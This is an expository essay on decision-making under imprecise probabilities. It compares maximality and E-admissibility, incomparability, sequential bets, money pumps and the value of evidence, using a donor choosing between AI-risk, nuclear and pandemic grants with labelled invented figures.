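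Mogensen's other objection to E-admissibility is that whether a grant is permissible can depend on which other grants are available. If the donor is choosing between the AI grant and the pandemic grant at 4, both are E-admissible, and the same is true of the nuclear grant and the pandemic grant. When all three are available, the pandemic grant isn't E-admissible. If the nuclear organisation then withdrew its application, the pandemic grant would become permissible, although nothing about it or the AI grant had changed. Under maximality, one grant rules out another only if it is better on every probability function, and that depends on the two grants alone. Mogensen calls this property binary independence.

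This advantage mostly disappears for a donor who can divide the money, because they can then split it between AI and nuclear work, and that option rules out the pandemic grant under maximality too. If the nuclear organisation withdraws, the split is no longer possible, and the pandemic grant becomes permissible again under both rules. Maximality still has the advantage that the donor can name the better option.

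Neither rule satisfies Sen's condition β, a reasonable-sounding consistency requirement that if two options are both permissible on a small menu, a larger menu must permit both or neither. Suppose a second AI organisation applies, and its grant is worth 10q + 1. This grant dominates the first AI grant but not the nuclear grant, so the first AI grant becomes impermissible while the nuclear grant stays permissible. The violation seems harmless, because the two original grants were incomparable, not equal. It also suggests that when several grants are incomparable, finding more options can help by shortening the list of permissible ones.

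Mogensen thinks the choice of rule could matter for real donations. Consider someone choosing between anti-malaria bed nets and the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which arranges special experiences for seriously ill children. Make-A-Wish might beat the nets on some probability function because the nets would increase the population, with bad results. But a family-planning charity would presumably do even better on that function, because it addresses the problem directly. If, for each function, some alternative beats Make-A-Wish, then Make-A-Wish is not E-admissible. It can still be maximal, because there may be no single alternative that beats it on every function. Mogensen isn't sure that the alternatives exist, since many sensible-looking programmes have had no effect or have made things worse.

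### Are options that are never best impermissible?

DiGiovanni argues that people are unaware of so many possible consequences that they have no grounds for preferring any action to another based on impartial consequences alone. From 17 to 23 August 2026, the EA Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good with their time and money, held a week of critiques of this argument (EA Forum, *Cluelessness Critiques Week*, 2026). Elliott Thornley's *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions* won first prize out of 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett, *Results*, 2026).

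Thornley calls an option nowhere-optimal if no function in the representor makes it best, that is, if it isn't E-admissible. The main example has the same structure as the three grants. You know nothing about whether some claim is true, so your credences in it run from below 1% to above 99%. You can choose to save 100 lives if the claim is true, 100 lives if it is false, or 1 life for certain. Neither bet dominates saving 1 life, but saving 1 life is never the best option. Thornley thinks choosing it would plainly be wrong.

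Thornley also has an argument for anyone who doesn't share that intuition. If you toss a coin to decide which bet to take, you save an expected 50 lives on every function, which dominates saving 1. If dominance justifies a preference, you are justified in preferring the coin toss, so DiGiovanni is wrong to conclude that no such preference is justified. By the general result about mixtures, every nowhere-optimal option is likewise dominated by some mixture. An option that is the sole best on some function can't be dominated, even by a mixture. Thornley therefore recommends never choosing a nowhere-optimal option and treating every option that is the sole best on some function as permissible. You can find one by calculating with the probabilities you would give if forced to name exact numbers.

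One worry is that a donor may know that some mixture dominates an option without being able to identify the mixture. Thornley replies that if you remember once finding a third option that was better than B but not better than A, and you can't remember what it was, choosing B still seems wrong. A commenter shared this intuition but was reluctant to let options that nobody can choose determine which choices are permissible.

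Jesse Clifton, one of the three judges, called the argument "really neat" but was not persuaded that it should guide action, because being best on one function is very weak support when the same option may be terrible on another. In his example, staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be an employee's sole best option on one function but terrible on another, where the employee should leave and campaign for a pause in AI development. Similarly, the donor's AI grant is best at q = 0.9 but worth only 1 at q = 0.1, where the nuclear grant is worth 9. Clifton would not let such weak support override other moral views, such as common-sense morality. Thornley agreed that an option could fail the rule and still be permissible once other moral views are taken into account.

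Clifton also doubts that anyone must prefer a coin toss to an option when neither result of the toss is better than that option. Once the coin lands heads, the donor holds an AI grant, which is not better than the pandemic grant, and has no reason to carry out the plan rather than switch. Thornley admits that the implications can be stranger. Suppose a fourth grant, worth 3.9 on every q, joins the menu with the pandemic grant at 4. A lottery with a 90% chance of the 3.9 grant, a 5% chance of the AI grant and a 5% chance of the nuclear grant is worth 3.51 + 0.5 = 4.01. It dominates the pandemic grant, so the donor would have to prefer it even though it delivers a worse grant 90% of the time.

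A possible repair is to add committee members who think the coin and the arrival of transformative AI are linked. A member who expects a late arrival after heads (q = 0.1) and an early one after tails (q = 0.9) values the coin toss at only 1, so the toss no longer dominates the pandemic grant. Thornley objects that nobody who reflected on the evidence would believe in such a link. Splitting the money evenly avoids this dispute because it involves no coin, so the new members also value it at 5. The donor also cannot abandon the plan partway, once both grants are paid.

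Clifton still doubts whether people can tell which options are nowhere-optimal. Thornley had proposed a test that compares an action with "flanking variants", slightly different versions of the same action. On this test, a $5 donation to Make-A-Wish is nowhere-optimal if no amount of reflection on your present evidence could lead you to think it better than both a $4.99 and a $5.01 donation. Clifton suspected that a similar argument would count against almost any action. Thornley replied that extreme actions, such as giving away all your money, could pass, but accepted that even these might fail when compared with making the same gift a millisecond earlier or later.

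Another commenter found a more basic error. The flanking test shows at most that $5.00 is not strictly better than its neighbours, but a nowhere-optimal action has to be strictly worse than some alternative on every function. The three donations might tie. Thornley conceded the point and gave a counterexample. Saving 50 lives for certain would never be the sole best option, but it would tie with both bets when the claim's probability was exactly 50%, and the coin toss, also worth 50, would not beat it. So the flanking test doesn't rule actions out. Thornley admits that it is much harder to answer the remaining question, which is whether reflection could lead you to judge that an action has the highest expected value of everything available, perhaps in a tie. A donor with a shortlist of three grants and an explicit value for each can answer it with a few lines of arithmetic, but someone considering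 every possible use of $5 can't answer it that way.

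## Reading a verdict of incomparability

With P1 to P4 in the representor, the grants are incomparable because the nuclear grant has the higher expected value on P4 and the AI grant has the higher expected value on the other three. A donor could also fail to find a better grant because the two are exactly equally good or because the calculation isn't finished. The donor can stop deliberating if the grants are tied and can finish the calculation if it is incomplete, but more arithmetic won't help if the grants are incomparable.

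### Testing with a small improvement

Lederman (2023), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, describes Mira, who owns five marbles and five matchsticks and loves them for different reasons. She can't decide whether to trade two marbles for four matchsticks. If she thought trading and not trading were equally good, one extra matchstick would persuade her to trade. But she still can't decide when offered five matchsticks, so she doesn't consider the original options equally good.

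Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, calls this attitude insensitive to mild sweetening. Philosophers use it to argue that two options can fail to be equally good even though neither is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives Joseph Raz's example of someone who could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and even a slightly improved legal career doesn't seem better than the musical one.

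The donor can run the same test by making the nuclear grant 10% more effective.

| Function | AI grant | Nuclear grant | Nuclear grant, 10% more effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 40,000 | 16,000 | 17,600 |
| P2 | 160,000 | 80,000 | 88,000 |
| P3 | 1,600,000 | 80,000 | 88,000 |
| P4 | 40,000 | 80,000 | 88,000 |

*Expected lives saved, in invented figures.*

P1, P2 and P3 still value the AI grant more, so there is still no ranking.

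Sweetening rules out a tie but not an unfinished calculation. Someone choosing quickly between saving 17 × 24 lives and 19 × 21 lives may not know which is more, and adding one life to either side wouldn't help. Working out the products, 408 and 399, would. The donor has to do the sums to exclude this explanation, but the table already contains them and the members still disagree.

A defender of exact credences can reply that with more reflection the donor would find one credence, and the ranking would follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar view about values, that the options are comparable but people don't know enough to compare them. A rival view is that "better than" is vague, like "bald", so one of the usual relations holds but it is indeterminate which.

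Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, distinguish incomparability that belongs to a person's preferences from incomparability due to missing information. The first kind can arise from a rule that ranks one option above another if it does at least as well on two of three criteria, unless it does much worse on the third. If a gap of 2 counts as "much worse", options that score (0, 0, 2) and (1, 1, 0) are incomparable under this rule, even though all the scores are known. The donor's case is mostly of the second kind, because both grants aim to save lives and the members differ only in the probabilities they assign. Better evidence could therefore in principle restore a ranking.

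### Evidence from experiments

In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) tested whether ordinary people distinguish "I don't know" from "equally good". They asked 639 people online to compare pairs of gambles on whether a dictionary website's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble might pay $14 if the word wasn't a verb and $2 if it was. Participants could prefer either gamble, rank them equally, or say they didn't know how they ranked them.

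To discourage careless answers, the researchers estimated each participant's preferences from their answers, leaving out any "I don't know", and paid some participants with a gamble they would like according to the estimate. The researchers explained the estimate only briefly unless participants clicked for more detail, which 27% did, so the incentive to be honest partly depended on trust.

Thirty-nine percent of participants said "I don't know" at least once, but they did so in only about 3% of comparisons. They seem to have understood the options, since when the two gambles were identical, 93% ranked them the same and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. In another group of 200 people, who faced some comparisons with missing or deliberately confusing payoffs, 76% said "I don't know" at least once.

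Forcing people to choose made them less consistent. Participants also compared the gambles without the "same" and "don't know" options, and in 14% of the cases where they had stated a clear preference, they now chose the other gamble. These reversals were most common on the questions where other people had said they didn't know. Some of the reversals could be errors or changes of mind, but they are a reason for a donor not to read much into a forced choice.

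The experiment is weaker evidence for sets of probabilities. In the economist Truman Bewley's model of incomplete preferences, which uses the same unanimity test as the donor, people cannot rank options because their beliefs are imprecise. But 36% of the participants who were certain of their probability for a verb said "I don't know" at least once, not much less than the 43% of uncertain participants who did. When Nielsen and Rigotti told new participants the exact probability, 37% said it at least once. They conclude that the difficulty came mainly from people's attitudes to risk. By contrast, Cettolin and Riedl, in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), found that about half of their subjects behaved as a version of Bewley's model predicts. Neither experiment can show whether a careful person ought to have incomplete preferences, and the stakes were a few dollars.

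### How deep the incomparability is

A 10% improvement isn't enough to rank the nuclear grant first, but a large enough improvement to either grant would produce a ranking. On each function, divide the AI grant's value by the nuclear grant's:

ρ(p) = E_p(AI grant) / E_p(nuclear grant)

The ratio ρ of the AI grant's value to the nuclear grant's is 2.5 on P1, 2 on P2, 20 on P3 and 0.5 on P4. To rank first, the AI grant would have to become more than twice as effective, because on P4 it is worth half as much as the nuclear grant. The nuclear grant would have to become more than twenty times as effective, because on P3 the AI grant is worth twenty times as much. In general, the AI grant must become more than 1/ρ_min times as effective to rank first, and the nuclear grant more than ρ_max times.

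These two factors measure how far the grants are from being comparable. If both were 1.05, a slightly cheaper project would make them comparable. With factors of 2 and 20, the donor could plausibly find an AI project twice as good as the one on offer, but probably not a nuclear project twenty times as good. The measure does reflect mild sweetening, since the 10% improvement to the nuclear grant changes the factors from 2 and 20 to 2.2 and 18.2.

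The donor can also use the factors to decide which evidence to look for. Ruling out P3 wouldn't produce a ranking, but it would lower the nuclear grant's factor to 2.5. Ruling out P4 would put the AI grant first. The measure is very sensitive to extreme members, though. A member who adopted the ratio of 59.8 million from the online essay on nuclear tail risk would raise the nuclear grant's factor to that figure and leave the AI grant's at 2.

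Multiplying stops working if some member thinks a grant does harm. If P4 expected the AI grant to cause 5,000 deaths, doubling the grant would cause 10,000, and no factor would put it first. The donor can then ask how many extra lives a grant would have to save on every function to come first. In the original table, the AI grant needs more than 40,000 and the nuclear grant more than 1,520,000. Unlike the factors, these amounts grow with the value at stake in a catastrophe. The economists Karni and Vierø also compare how incomplete different people's preferences are, and propose payment schemes that would give people a reason to report that incompleteness truthfully.

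### Ranking more than two dangers

Suppose the donor also has applications for work on engineered pandemics and on asteroids.

| Grant | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 40 | 160 | 1,600 | 40 |
| Nuclear | 16 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Pandemic | 10 | 60 | 70 | 50 |
| Asteroid | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

*Thousands of expected lives saved, in invented figures.*

The AI grant is incomparable with both the nuclear grant and the pandemic grant, because it is worse than both on P4 and better than both on every other function. But the nuclear grant is better than the pandemic grant on every function. Incomparability is therefore not transitive, and a donor who puts incomparable grants together in one tier will lose the order between the nuclear and pandemic grants.

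Four of the six pairs of grants can be ranked. The nuclear grant beats the pandemic grant, and the AI, nuclear and pandemic grants all beat the asteroid grant. The AI grant cannot be ranked against the nuclear or pandemic grant. The donor may therefore fund AI or nuclear work but not pandemic or asteroid work, so the disagreement about AI does not make every grant permissible.

Cailloux and Destercke describe methods that build partial rankings in this way, keeping only the preferences that hold on every model of a person that fits the available information. As new information rules out models, the ranking can gain preferences but never lose them. Likewise, removing any member of the donor's committee leaves the four existing rankings in place.

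### What the donor may conclude

Both maximality and E-admissibility let the donor fund either of two incomparable grants. This reflects the permissive view that an option is justified if no alternative is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this view maximization and attributes it to Amartya Sen. A stricter view requires the chosen option to be at least as good as every alternative, so the donor cannot justify either grant. Ruth Chang argues that a justified choice requires some positive relation between the options, but she thinks "on a par" is a fourth such relation besides better, worse and equal.

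The strict view fits the donor's case badly. The AI grant is worth at least 40,000 lives and the nuclear grant at least 16,000 on every function, so either is better than leaving the money unspent. Yet the strict view implies that the donor has no justified option. The permissive view allows either grant but rules out doing nothing.

Incomparability also doesn't mean that the choice is unimportant. If P3 is right, choosing the nuclear grant forgoes 1,520,000 expected lives, and if P4 is right, choosing the AI grant forgoes 40,000. The grants would still be incomparable if every value in the table were multiplied by a thousand. Nor does incomparability mean that the dangers are equal or small, since under P3 the risk of an AI catastrophe is 20% and the nuclear risk is 1%.

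### Are AI risk and nuclear risk incomparable?

The meaning of a verdict of incomparability depends on whether the donor is comparing dangers or grants. The dangers are incomparable if an existential catastrophe from AI is more probable than a nuclear one on some of the donor's probability functions and less probable on others.

In most published estimates, the extinction risk from AI is about five times that from nuclear war, so a committee made up of those estimates would rank AI as the bigger danger. The donor's committee fails to rank the two risks only if it includes a member with a view as unusual as P4's. A member who combined Fodor's 0.0005% for AI with the superforecasters' 0.074% for nuclear war would be enough, and nobody has shown that such a view is unreasonable.

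In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' medians ranked nuclear war above AI as a cause of catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity, while the experts' medians ranked AI first. A committee whose two members held these views couldn't rank the dangers. It could rank AI first if the superforecasters' figure for AI rose from 2.13% to above their 4% for nuclear war, which is plausible given how fast AI has progressed since.

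The grants are harder to rank than the dangers, because the shares of risk they remove, s, matter as well as the risks, r. The grants are incomparable if

(r_AI × s_AI) / (r_nuclear × s_nuclear)

is above 1 for some members and below 1 for others. Suppose every member agrees that the AI risk is five times the nuclear risk. The AI grant is then better only if no member thinks that the nuclear grant removes five or more times as large a share of its risk. Even the well-informed donor in the earlier example had to allow for a nuclear share ten times the AI share, and the published estimates of the shares are far less certain. So a donor who uses sets should expect typical AI and nuclear grants to be incomparable at present, even if AI is clearly the bigger danger.

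No published work seems to have compared the two risks with a set of probability functions and a test for dominance. Denkenberger and colleagues' model compares spending on the two but uses a single distribution. Mogensen uses the closest method, applying maximality to the priorities effective altruists have proposed. He concludes that no compelling decision theory both takes deep uncertainty about the long term seriously and supports the usual priorities. His argument relies on indirect effects, which the comparison so far leaves out.

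### Degrees of preference

P4 alone removes the ranking, however large the margins on the other three functions. Magnus Vinding objected to this kind of veto in an August 2026 essay, which shared second prize in the competition Thornley won. In one of his examples, a group of beings faces lifelong torture, and maximality permits you to do nothing even though the expected effect of acting ranges from adding a nanosecond of torture to preventing all of it.

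Vinding also objects to sudden jumps from no preference to a full preference. Suppose an action's expected value ranges from just below zero to 1,000,000. A tiny piece of evidence that raises the bottom of the range to just above zero creates a full preference for the action, while much stronger evidence about the rest of the range changes nothing. If the ends of the range are vague, it may even be unclear whether the jump has happened. Vinding accepts that dominance justifies a full preference, but he thinks there can be reason to favour one option without it, and he proposes preferences that come in degrees.

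He offers a simple formula as an illustration. Let M be the midpoint of an option's range of expected values and h half the width of the range. If neither option dominates, the degree to which A is favoured over B is

(M_A − M_B) / (h_A + h_B)

The AI grant's range is 40,000 to 1,600,000, so its midpoint M is 820,000 and its half-width h is 780,000. For the nuclear grant, M is 48,000 and h is 32,000. The degree is 772,000 / 812,000, or 0.95 in favour of AI. Removing P4 would raise it to 1, so the one member that reverses the ranking makes only a small difference.

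But 0.95 doesn't measure how much the members agree. Suppose P1 and P2 came to share P4's view, so that three of the four members valued the nuclear grant at 80,000 lives and the AI grant at 40,000. The degree in favour of AI would still be 0.95, because P3 alone sets the top of the AI range. A single outlier, which could previously block a ranking, can now decide one. Vinding suggests adding information about which functions are better supported. One commenter objected that if the set exists because reasons can't decide between its members, nothing in it can make one member count for more than another. Vinding replied that plausibility surely fades gradually rather than stopping at a sharp edge. A donor who added this information would be close to putting weights on the committee's members, as Carr recommends.

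One of the competition's judges objected that adding the same background to both options can reverse the result. Suppose someone else has already funded a project that P4 expects to save 10 million lives whichever grant the donor makes, and that the other members expect to save none. The AI range becomes 40,000 to 10,040,000 and the nuclear range 16,000 to 10,080,000. The midpoints are now 5,040,000 and 5,048,000, so the formula favours the nuclear grant, even though no member's comparison of the two grants has changed.

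Vinding gives his own example in which the degree swings from 0.5 in favour of one option to 0.5 in favour of the other. He defends the reversal by arguing that the donor is comparing expectations about total outcomes, which the background does affect, and he points out that reversals can happen only where maximality gives no ranking anyway. He also thinks maximality's implications are worse. Still, the reversal is a serious problem for someone choosing between grants, because they would have to estimate everything else happening in the world, including things their choice cannot affect.

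The judge suggested instead subtracting one option's expected value from the other's under each probability function, then taking the midpoint of the differences. Any background value the two options share cancels. The AI grant's lead over the nuclear grant ranges from −40,000 to 1,520,000, so the midpoint favours the AI grant by 740,000. But with three or more options, this rule can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

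| Grant | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Nuclear | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Pandemic | 1 | 0 | 2 |

AI leads nuclear by 2, −1 and −1, so the midpoint of its lead is 0.5. Nuclear leads pandemic, and pandemic leads AI, by the same three figures in different orders, so those midpoints are also 0.5. The rule therefore ranks AI above nuclear, nuclear above pandemic, and pandemic above AI. The judge knew about the cycles but wasn't sure that preferences in degrees have to avoid them.

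Burone and Decancq (2026), in *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, show that any procedure for turning incomplete preferences into a complete ranking of people's well-being involves a substantive value judgment. The midpoint of differences involves one too, since it gives the two most extreme members all the influence. With only two grants it cannot produce a cycle, so the donor could use it to resolve the incomparability in favour of AI. The margin would be 740,000 lives, which comes almost entirely from P3's 20%.

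## Making a series of choices between incomparable options

Under maximality, a donor choosing between two incomparable grants may fund either. But most funders choose again every few months, and a series of permissible choices can add up to a total that is worse than another the donor could have had, according to every probability function in the donor's set.

### Two bets with a guaranteed profit

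Elga gave the best-known example. You know in advance that someone will offer you two bets on a claim H, one right after the other. You care only about money, and you will learn nothing about H between the two offers. Bet A pays $15 if H is false and costs you $10 if it is true. Bet B pays $15 if H is true and costs you $10 if it is false. If you take both, you win one, lose the other and gain $5 for certain.

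If p is your credence in H, the expected values are

Bet A: 15(1 − p) − 10p = 15 − 25p

Bet B: 15p − 10(1 − p) = 25p − 10

Bet A is worth taking when p is below 0.6, and bet B when p is above 0.4. Every exact credence meets at least one condition, so nobody with an exact credence would refuse both bets. But suppose your credence runs from 0.1 to 0.8. Bet A's expected value then ranges from −$5 to $12.50, and bet B's from −$7.50 to $10. Both maximality and E-admissibility let you refuse A and then refuse B. You would get nothing, when taking both bets would have guaranteed you $5.

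The three grants from the comparison of maximality and E-admissibility produce the same problem. The nuclear grant saves an expected 10(1 − q) thousand lives, the AI grant 10q thousand and the pandemic grant 4 thousand, where q is the probability that transformative AI comes soon and ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. Suppose the donor chooses between nuclear and pandemic work in spring, and between AI and pandemic work in autumn. In thousands of lives, the nuclear grant's lead over the pandemic grant is 6 − 10q, and the AI grant's lead is 10q − 4. These leads equal the expected values of Elga's two bets divided by 2.5.

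| Spring, autumn | q = 0.1 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, AI | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Nuclear, pandemic | 13 | 9 | 5 |
| Pandemic, AI | 5 | 9 | 13 |
| Pandemic, pandemic | 8 | 8 | 8 |

*Thousands of expected lives saved over both rounds, in invented figures.*

Choosing the pandemic grant twice is permissible one round at a time, but it saves 2,000 fewer expected lives than the top row on every probability function. If the donor chose among the four rows at once, either rule would exclude the last one. (An even split within a single round beat the pandemic grant for the same reason.)

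### Can a rule for sets prevent this?

Levi accepted that a rational person may refuse both bets. According to Elga, Levi saw no obligation to use the same probability in two separate decisions, and thought that requiring it would make people's judgments too rigid over time. Elga finds this implausible, but offers no argument against it beyond asking readers to imagine someone who wants only money and turns down both bets.

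Some stricter rules do require you to take the guaranteed profit. If you always bet by the midpoint of your range, here 0.45, you take both bets. But you must then value at exactly $45 a ticket that pays $100 if H is true, and Elga thinks that if your evidence can't support an exact credence, it can't support an exact price either. Judging each option by its lowest expected value also secures the profit, as Mogensen explains, provided that you reason backwards from the last bet. If you had refused A, you would refuse B, because B alone could have an expected value as low as −$7.50. If you had taken A, you would take B to lock in the profit. So you take both. Mogensen objects that such pessimism may be rationally permitted but is surely not required.

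Another proposal is that refusing bet A should narrow your probability range to 0.6–0.8, so that you then want bet B. Elga replies that, by the same logic, putting on a raincoat would have to make you more confident of rain. The donor would likewise have to treat turning down a nuclear grant as evidence that transformative AI is coming soon.

The most natural proposals are that refusing bet A commits you to a plan to accept bet B, or that a sequence of choices can be irrational even if each choice in it is fine. Elga replies to both with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. He compares a situation where she considers B after refusing A with one where she was never offered A. Taking or refusing B has exactly the same consequences for her in both situations, so Elga concludes that rationality can't require her to accept B in one and leave it optional in the other. He also argues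 that if Sally doesn't mind breaking plans, a rule against breaking them has no authority over her.

Sally's case shows that the second decision, taken alone, gives no reason to consider the first. But a funder who cares about the total over both rounds has a reason, before the first round, to prevent the bad sequence. The funder can sign the spring and autumn grants together, or promise the AI organisation its money in advance. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, use the example of Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast because he could predict what he would do when he heard the sirens. Such a commitment changes which options are open later, so it doesn't depend on any special rule about keeping plans.

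Sarah Moss offers a psychological answer, which Lennertz (2022) develops in *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance*. Moss holds that someone with an imprecise credence must "identify" with one exact credence in the range whenever they act. People can't usually switch from 0.8 to 0.1 in the few seconds between Elga's bets, so refusing both is typically irrational. Over a longer period they can change their minds, which Moss thinks is often reasonable. In her example, you can't tell whether your elderly mother would be happier living with you or with your sister in a distant city. One evening you think she would be happier with you, so you refuse to trade five local bus tickets for 5,000 air miles. The next morning you lean the other way and refuse to trade 5,000 miles for six bus tickets, even though making both trades would have gained you a ticket.

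This seems a fair account of why people who act this way aren't fools. It's less reassuring for a funder. Funding rounds are months apart, which leaves plenty of time for a change of mind, but the 2,000 expected lives are lost either way. The dispute continues. In July 2026, an EA Forum post linking to Elga's paper gave sharp probabilities as a reason not to worry about DiGiovanni's unawareness argument.

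### A money pump

A money pump is a series of trades that a person's preferences allow but that leaves them worse off than at the start, whereas Elga's bets make people miss a profit. In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield describe someone who has no preference between A and B, or between A and B+, a slightly better version of B. The person swaps A for B, pays ten cents to upgrade to B+, and swaps back to A. They now have A again but ten cents less, and their preferences allow them to repeat the trades.

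Someone who sees the whole cycle coming can avoid it, so Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, designed a pump that works on people who look ahead. It relies on a principle of precaution, under which you shouldn't take a step that might lead, through permissible choices, to something worse than you could get by not taking it, unless it might also lead to something better.

Suppose the donor has pledged money to the AI grant and knows that four offers to change the pledge will follow. Accepting any offer ends the series, and refusing all four leaves the AI grant in place. The donor reasons backwards, so the table starts with the last offer.

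| Offer | If the donor accepts | If the donor refuses | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Nuclear grant less a 1% fee | Full AI grant | Either, because they are incomparable |
| 3 | Full nuclear grant | Full AI grant, or nuclear less 1% | Accept, as a precaution |
| 2 | AI grant less 2% | Full nuclear grant | Either, because they are incomparable |
| 1 | AI grant less 1% | AI less 2%, or full nuclear grant | Accept, as a precaution |

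The donor accepts the first offer and pays 1% for an AI grant that was already fully funded. Someone who could rank the two grants would have avoided this. Gustafsson concludes that rational preferences must be complete, meaning that for any two options a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them.

The argument relies on decision-tree separability, the assumption that what you should choose at a later point depends only on the options still open, as if you had started there. Without this assumption, the donor can refuse anything worse than an option they have already turned down. On reaching offer 4, the donor has turned down the full nuclear grant and so refuses the nuclear grant with a fee. Refusing offer 3 is then safe, because doing so leads to the full AI grant. The donor also refuses offer 2, which is worse than offer 1, and so has no reason to take offer 1 as a precaution.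 The donor ends up with either the full AI grant or the full nuclear grant and pays no fee.

Gustafsson objects that this lets sunk costs decide, since by offer 4 the full nuclear grant is gone and regretting it doesn't improve the remaining options. Gustafsson is right about what the options are worth, but the donor has no preference between them, so using the past to pick one loses nothing. It is harder to say whether rationality requires the donor to pick this way or merely allows it. If it is only allowed, Gustafsson's argument still works, because the donor might choose otherwise. The post *There are no coherence theorems* makes the more general point that money-pump arguments are not theorems and depend on substantive assumptions. A funder can easily follow a policy of this kind, and doing so is enough to avoid the fee whether or not rationality requires it.

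### Two sealed envelopes

Incomparable options also cause problems when chance decides which one you get. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to decide which of two sealed envelopes holds the AI grant and which holds the nuclear grant, then makes the grant in the right-hand envelope 1% more effective. Hare's puzzle, now called opaque sweetening, is whether the donor should choose the right-hand envelope.

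| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left-hand envelope | AI | Nuclear |
| Right-hand envelope | Nuclear, 1% better | AI, 1% better |

One argument for choosing the right-hand envelope is that both envelopes give an even chance of each grant, and the right-hand one has better versions of both. This argument relies on stochastic dominance, the principle that one should prefer a gamble that gives the same chances of better outcomes. The argument against is that the donor knows the coin has already landed and that, whichever way it landed, what is in the right-hand envelope is not better than what is in the left-hand one. Bales and colleagues defend the principle that an option is permissible if its outcome is no worse than those of the alternatives in every possible state of the world, which would allow either envelope.

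Hare also set out an argument from deference for allowing either envelope, although Bales and colleagues report that he leans towards a theory that conflicts with their principle. The argument is that if you know a fully informed version of yourself would not prefer the right-hand envelope, you may share that attitude now. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, answer that people can't always defer in this way. Suppose one gamble gives you a slightly better prize on heads and another gives you the same better prize on tails. Your informed self would not be indifferent between them, but you should be indifferent before you see the coin. Anyone who relies on deference therefore has to explain why you may share your informed self's lack of preference but not its lack of indifference.

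Francis and Gustafsson also give a positive argument, using an apple, an orange and some poison. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two items you get. You should not care whether you get the apple on heads and the poison on tails or the reverse, since the apple and the poison are clearly comparable. The same goes for the orange and the poison. They prove that you should then not care whether you get the apple on heads and the orange on tails or the reverse, assuming that preferences are transitive and that you can ignore any state in which two gambles give the same outcome. In the envelope case, swapping the grants therefore makes no difference, so the 1% improvement decides the choice.

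Lederman found a related conflict. Mira can't decide whether to trade two marbles for four matchsticks, or whether to trade two matchsticks for four marbles. A coin toss between the two trades has an expected gain of one marble and one matchstick, which Mira would happily accept as a gift. If Mira prefers the toss to doing nothing, Mira violates negative dominance, the principle that you should prefer one gamble to another only if you prefer one of its possible prizes to one of the other's. If Mira doesn't prefer the toss, and is neutral about risk in each good separately, Mira violates independence, the standard axiom that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, shouldn't change which you prefer.

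People disagree about which to give up. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman 2023) shows that a consistent theory can keep negative dominance and stochastic dominance while weakening independence. Francis and Gustafsson reject negative dominance, using the example of a job that offers $160,000 a year and 35 days' holiday. The alternative is a coin toss between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days, which averages only $150,000 and 30 days. You could sensibly prefer the definite offer to the toss, even if you don't prefer it to either package. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, see the conflict as a reason to doubt that values are ever incomparable. They show that if some values are incomparable, then, given some plausible background assumptions, negative dominance conflicts with the principle that a lottery is better if it gives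 some people unambiguously better prospects and everyone else equally good ones.

The donor with a set of probabilities has an easier problem than Mira, who can't rank the prizes themselves. The donor can always rank numbers of lives saved, and is unsure only about the probabilities. If the coin is independent of the arrival of transformative AI on every probability function in the set, the left-hand envelope is worth 5,000 lives on each function and the right-hand one 5,050, so maximality requires the right-hand envelope. Neither the AI grant nor the nuclear grant dominates the pandemic grant, but, as before, a coin toss between them does. This doesn't violate negative dominance, because the grants are gambles rather than final prizes, and some of their possible results are better than 4,000 lives.

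### When to pay for research first

A donor who can't rank two causes might want to fund research before choosing. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, for someone with an exact credence, free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision. The evidence lets you pick the best option for each possible finding, and the average value of those choices is at least as high as the value of always picking the option that is best on average.

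Bradley and Steele show that this can fail with a set of probabilities. In their example, somebody divides 10 black and 10 white marbles between two urns of 10, in proportions you don't know. A coin toss selects an urn, and you can bet on drawing a black marble from it, winning 3 if you're right and losing 1 if you're wrong. Your credence in black is exactly 0.5, so the bet is worth 1 and you should take it. But if you first learn, for free, which urn the coin selected, your credence in black dilates to the whole range from 0 to 1, because you don't know that urn's proportions. The bet is then worth anything from −1 to 3, which makes it incomparable with not betting.

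If you judge options by their worst case, you know you would refuse the bet after learning, so you would pay almost 1 to remain ignorant. Maximality handles this better, since Bradley and Steele prove that it always permits gathering free evidence, although it sometimes also permits paying to avoid it. Each committee member expects the evidence to help if that member makes the later choice. Since the committee might choose as that member would, no member can be sure that learning is worse. Bradley and Steele argue that no plausible rule for sets of probabilities does better than maximality.

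Research can therefore make a choice harder if it reveals a fact whose relevance nobody understands. For example, a study of which kind of AI system will arrive first could make the choice harder for a donor who has no idea which kind a safety project would suit.

A study of timing would be more useful in the three-grant example. If it showed for certain whether transformative AI was coming soon, the donor could fund the right grant and save 10,000 lives on every probability function. Without the study, the AI or nuclear grant is worth at most 9,000 lives, so the study is better than either if it costs less than a tenth of the budget, assuming a smaller grant does proportionately less good.

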